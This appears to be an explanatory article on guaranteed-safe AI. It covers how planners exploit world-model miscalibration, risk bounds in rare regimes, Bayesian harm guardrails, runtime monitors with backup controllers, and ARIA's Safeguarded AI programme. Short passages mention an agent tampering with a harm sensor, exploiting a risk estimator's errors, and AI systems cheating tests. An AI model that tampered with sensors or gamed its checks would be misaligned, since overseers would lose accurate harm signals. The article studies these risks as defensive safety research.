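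Suppose a model has an error of 0.2 on icy roads and none elsewhere. If ice makes up 0.1% of the test steps, the average error is 0.0002. If a vehicle later spends 3% of its steps on ice, the ratio of ice in use to ice in testing is 30, and the average error rises to 0.006. Over ten steps, the error can then add up to 0.06 to the risk, instead of 0.002. If the test data contain no ice, the ratio is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

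A good calibration score is weaker evidence than a small $\bar{e}$, in which overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner can raise the ratio $C$ even if the surroundings stay the same. Suppose a vehicle can choose from 1,000 routes. On 999 of them, the true risk is 0.1% and the model predicts it correctly. On the other, the true risk is 20% but the model predicts 0.05%. If the test data came from routes picked at random, one test trip in 1,000 took the bad route. A planner that minimises predicted risk takes it every time, so $C$ is 1,000. A verifier that relies on the same model will approve the choice.

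*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a similar danger for a warehouse delivery robot. The robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts, which were not in the model's training data, drive through it.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often longer planning makes a plan worse. They used published world models that predict a compressed version of future camera images. In each of 30 rounds, a standard planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and drew the next samples from a distribution fitted to those 30. They ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.

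In the Wall task, which requires moving between two rooms through a door, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Some of these losses could be due to chance, because a borderline plan may succeed in one round and fail in the next. On two of the tasks, the overall success rate fell by only three or four percentage points from its peak. But Tian and colleagues could compare a failed final plan with an earlier successful one on 61 problems in Wall and 21 in a robot-arm task. In every case, the model assigned the failed plan the lower cost, so the planner had moved to a plan that the model wrongly rated as better.

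Checking whether a plan looks unfamiliar did not help much. The best novelty score based on the model's predictions had an AUROC (0.5 is guessing) of 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on the robot arm task. The planner had searched for predicted futures that end at the goal, so even the failed plans had familiar-looking endings. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on the robot arm task.

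Checking the actions worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the sum of the actions between two consecutive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match it. This raised the final success rate on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. About a quarter of the plans still failed, so the check does not justify a safety proof.

Another remedy is to train the model on trajectories that the planner produces. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) repeatedly adds these trajectories to the training data, so that the data covers the situations the planner leads to. The updated model has new errors, however, so engineers need to measure its error again on the plans that the planner produces with it.

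### A rare regime that breaks the bound

Miscalibration in a single rare regime can invalidate a guarantee. Suppose a regulator allows a harm probability of at most 0.0001 per episode, and a dangerous regime occurs in one episode in 1,000. The model predicts a 1% chance of harm in that regime, but the true chance is 20%. The model is correct in all other episodes.

| | Share of episodes | Harm in the model | True harm | Contribution in the proof | True contribution |
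|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare regime | 0.1% | 1% | 20% | 0.00001 | 0.00020 |
| Other episodes | 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.00006 | 0.00025 |

The verifier correctly calculates a risk of 0.00006 in the model and certifies the system, but the real risk is two and a half times the limit. Even if the other episodes carried no risk, the rare regime would bring the total to twice the limit.

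An aggregate calibration test will probably miss this. The average predicted harm is 0.00019 below the true frequency, so the regime adds at most 0.00019 to the ECE. In 10,000 test episodes, the regime should appear about ten times and cause two accidents. There is about a 14% chance that it causes none.

A company could ignore the model and test the limit directly. If the true risk per episode is $p$, the probability of seeing no harm in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. To support a limit of 0.0001 with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% when $p = 0.0001$:

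$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \;\approx\; 30{,}000.$$

The system in the example would almost certainly fail this test. But a system with a true risk of 0.00006, which meets the limit, would have only a 17% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without harm. The company would need many more episodes to certify it.

A targeted test needs far fewer episodes if engineers know about the regime and can create it on purpose. The other episodes contribute 0.00005 to the risk, which leaves 0.00005 for the rare regime and so allows at most a 5% chance of harm whenever it occurs. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 harm-free episodes in the regime, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 5%. The company must still show that the regime is as rare as it assumes and that ordinary episodes are as safe as the model predicts.

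### Sets of models and safety margins

A world model that returns a set of distributions can allow for calibration errors. Where human behaviour is too complex to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. A verifier for a self-driving car could then require the car to be safe however a pedestrian moves, up to a maximum speed. Such a proof doesn't depend on the calibration of a pedestrian model, but it fails if someone runs faster than the maximum.

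In the example, the set would contain a range of harm probabilities for the rare regime. If engineers have observed ten episodes there and two ended in harm, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%. At the upper end, the regime contributes 0.00056, and the verifier correctly does not certify the system. With so few observations, it would also fail to certify a safe system, because the upper limit would be far above 5% even if none of the ten episodes ended in harm.

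Engineers can also measure how far a real system's behaviour differs from a simulator's and widen the model's range of possible outcomes to match. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) does this with $N$ trials. With confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$, the widened range contains the real system's behaviour with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The formula is the same as for harm-free episodes, so if behaviour outside the range could be harmful and the limit is 0.0001, this method also needs about 30,000 trials. The probability applies to situations drawn in the same way as the trials, so it may not hold for those a planner seeks out.

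Assumptions about the system can reduce the amount of data needed. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulator's error as a function of the state and the control input, and the bound holds across the whole state space with a stated probability. Extending measurements to untested states in this way requires assuming a limit on how quickly the error can change from one state to the next. A patch of ice between two dry test points, for example, would violate that limit.

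*SPiDR* instead uses the disagreement among simulators with different physical settings to bound the gap between simulation and reality. Its theorem includes a separate term for mismatch that no setting can remove. If none of the simulators includes ice, their predictions may agree perfectly and still be wrong, like the neural networks' predictions of a car's speed in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. Engineers then have to estimate the remaining mismatch by other means.

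### Bounding harm over plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive the set of models from Bayesian probabilities. They assign a prior probability to each theory in a list of theories about the world. As data arrive, theories that predicted the data well gain probability. A guardrail then evaluates each proposed action using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

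A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta \, P(\text{true})$, where $P(\text{true})$ is the prior probability of the correct theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the correct theory stays in the plausible set forever. The highest harm probability assigned by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true one. The guarantee holds even if the data are not independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes.

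Suppose three theories had equal prior probabilities and now stand as follows.

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% |
| B | 0.08 | 20% |
| C | 0.02 | 90% |

The average prediction is 4.3%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, theories A and B are plausible and the bound is 20%, but the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 85%. To raise that probability to 95%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.017. Theory C is then also plausible, and the bound rises to 90%.

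This approach suits the rare regime well. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, one giving a 1% chance of harm per episode in the regime and the other 20%. After ten harm-free episodes there, the second theory still has a probability of about 11%. A 95% guarantee would keep it in the plausible set, so the guardrail would keep using a 20% chance of harm. A single fitted model would probably have predicted 1%.

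The guarantee requires a correct theory with a prior probability above zero. If every theory on the list leaves out ice, more data will not fix the omission. Even if the list contains the correct theory, its prior may be tiny among the millions of theories needed for a complex environment. $\alpha$ must then be even smaller, and the plausible set may include theories under which almost everything is forbidden.

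Bengio and colleagues saw this in an experiment with a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if the payout was too high. There were 1,024 possible payout rules, all equally likely at first, so a 95% guarantee needed an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly every action. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ performed about as well as averaging over the payout rules. With large values, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

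An agent might also interfere with the data. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when a sensor records harm make identical predictions as long as the sensor works. Bengio and colleagues show that both theories are likely to remain in the cautious set until the sensor first fails. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the correct theory, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt.

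In practice, neural networks would have to estimate the probabilities of the theories. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask how to keep an agent from learning to exploit the risk estimator's errors. The estimator's calibration would need testing in the same way as a world model's, including on the actions the agent chooses.

### Calibration and coverage by regime

If a model is multicalibrated over the safety-relevant regimes, its predicted harm is right on average in each one, so the total stays right when some regimes become more common. This holds only if the cases within each regime stay similar. A planner that picks the routes whose harm is most underestimated within "night driving" can cause more harm than expected from the regime's average.

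The tolerance must also be small enough to catch errors in rare regimes. An algorithm that ignores size-weighted errors below 0.01 will miss the rare regime in the example, where the weighted error is only 0.00019. Collecting the 59 episodes needed to check that regime would take about 59,000 episodes sampled at random, so listing the regime saves effort only if engineers can stage it or already have records of it.

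Group-wise conformal prediction gives each regime its own margin, based only on held-out errors from that regime. With $n$ held-out cases, the smallest miss rate it can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, so 19 cases are enough to guarantee a 5% miss rate. The rare regime makes up 0.1% of cases. If every miss in it leads to harm and every other case is safe, the overall probability of harm is at most 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, which is within the limit. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.0001 within the regime would take 9,999 held-out cases from it.

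Without assumptions about the data, no method can extend a coverage guarantee from listed groups to every individual input unless its predictions are too wide to be useful. Suppose a set of inputs makes up one millionth of all cases. A sample of 10,000 held-out cases will contain none of them 99% of the time, so it usually gives no information about their outcomes. A method that guarantees coverage for those inputs must therefore allow for almost any outcome. The same argument applies to any set this small, so the method must do this for all inputs.

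Engineers therefore have to either choose which regimes to protect or assume that similar inputs behave similarly. Choosing regimes leaves out dangers that nobody listed, and assuming similarity fails where conditions change abruptly.

### Monitors and backup systems

When a guarantee can't cover every condition, a system can check whether it is still operating in the tested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions of the world model while the system runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when they no longer hold. Turning off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup must be able to stop the car safely. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely.

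Whether this rescues the bound depends on how many dangerous cases the monitor catches. Suppose the backup has a 2% chance of causing harm in the rare regime, compared with 20% for the main controller. If the monitor detects 90% of the cases, the regime contributes

$$0.001 \times (0.1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.02) = 0.000038.$$

Adding the other episodes brings the total risk to 0.000088, which meets the limit. The monitor must catch at least 83% of the cases to stay within that limit. On Su and colleagues' ImageNet benchmarks, the best novelty detector flagged at most 16% of images with unseen subtypes when it flagged 5% of familiar ones. If the monitor caught only 15% of the cases, the total risk would be about 0.00022.

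A monitor for a known condition, such as a road sensor that detects ice, can do much better because it does not rely on the world model to detect its own errors. A monitor like Cao and Bansal's filter can also catch unexpected conditions, but only after a prediction has gone wrong. Delgrange proposes that agents continuously update a measure of the model's reliability and use it to limit how far ahead they plan. In the warehouse, the verifier would mark the untested shortcut as uncertified. Delgrange notes that current estimates of this kind are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution.

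### Guarantees from real trajectories

Tangri and Calliess avoid the problem with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator. Their method, Dejavu, starts with a safe policy that is already in use and trains a possible replacement in simulation. It then uses real runs of the old policy to estimate how much harm the replacement would cause. If the new policy would take an action 90% of the time and the old one takes it 50% of the time, Dejavu gives runs with that action a weight of 1.8. It approves the replacement only if an upper bound on the expected harm is below the limit.

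The bound stays valid no matter how often engineers check it as data arrive. Dejavu also divides a fixed error budget among all future tests, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below a chosen level. A poor simulator produces replacement policies that fail the test or need more data to pass, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Tangri and Calliess trained policies for three tasks in deliberately optimistic simulators and deployed them in different simulated environments, not on physical robots. Dejavu stayed within its 10% error budget and earned more reward than the other safe methods. *SPiDR* was also safe, but with a penalty tuned for each environment.

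The weights can become very large because they multiply across actions. Ten actions with a weight of 1.8 each give a product of 357. Dejavu therefore caps the weights and assumes that the true weights never exceed the cap. If they do, the method can underestimate the harm. Keeping the new policy close to the old one reduces this risk but also limits how much each update can improve the policy. Dejavu also assumes that runs are independent and that the environment does not change.

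Bounding rare harm still requires a lot of data. For episodes with a single decision and a harm limit of 0.0001, the paper's formula implies at least 60,000 runs on average at 95% confidence, even for a policy that never causes harm. If the weights are capped at 10, the figure is about 600,000. An accurate world model could reduce the number of runs needed, but the guarantee would then depend again on the model's errors.

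### The dispute over learned world models

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI object that a proof applies only to symbols, not to the world. Engineers who verified landing software for the Mars rover Perseverance could show that the code matched its design, but they could not prove that the parachute would open or that the rover would land safely. A self-driving car adds uncertain sensors and unpredictable people, and no manufacturer can prove that its cars will never crash. Critics therefore regard figures derived from a world model as estimates, however rigorous the calculation.

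The critics' case is strongest for the threats that most worry AI safety researchers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest screening DNA sequences with a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such plans would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Even a complete physical theory would not be enough, because a prediction also needs detailed data about the cells in question. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this point and propose to infer the missing facts from data while allowing for uncertainty.

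Defenders reply that a guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm that includes the model's uncertainty, rather than a claim of certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade, even though it did not describe every bolt perfectly. However, a planner, unlike a bridge, can search for weaknesses in its designers' calculations.

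Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good argument against the claim that the world is too chaotic to predict at all. But a safety proof needs accurate predictions wherever the system might go, including rare regimes that a planner would never choose. A planner can avoid situations that are hard to predict, so it needs accurate predictions only along the path it follows.

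The two sides disagree less about systems with a limited scope. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of guaranteeing that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials, which requires little modelling of the outside world. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. The evidence on calibration also favours this narrower use. Engineers can list and test the operating conditions of a warehouse robot, but they have no comparable list for an AI system that advises millions of people.

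### ARIA's change of course

The largest programme discussed here is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, designed it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for using powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

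ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025, announced that the programme would no longer fund a planned team to develop specialised AI systems that could use its verification tools. It would instead expand the tools and extend them to software and hardware verification. Davidad explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. As a possible demonstration, davidad suggested a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems from cyberattacks.

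ARIA later also cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, though existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original aim was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access. Rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA therefore prioritised cybersecurity, where it considered the need most urgent. Davidad became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

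In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to the verification tools. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. Neither reason concerns the calibration of world models.

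The change nevertheless affects how much the programme depends on learned models. A proof about software rests mainly on the rules of the programming language and on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, all of which people can write down and inspect. Davidad also noted that it is harder for AI systems to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. But the proof covers only the cases described by the specification and its assumptions, so people still have to check both.

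ARIA is still interested in physical systems. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and some of these would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller in one verified system. For scientific models of the climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA has not yet decided whether to open another call for applications that year.
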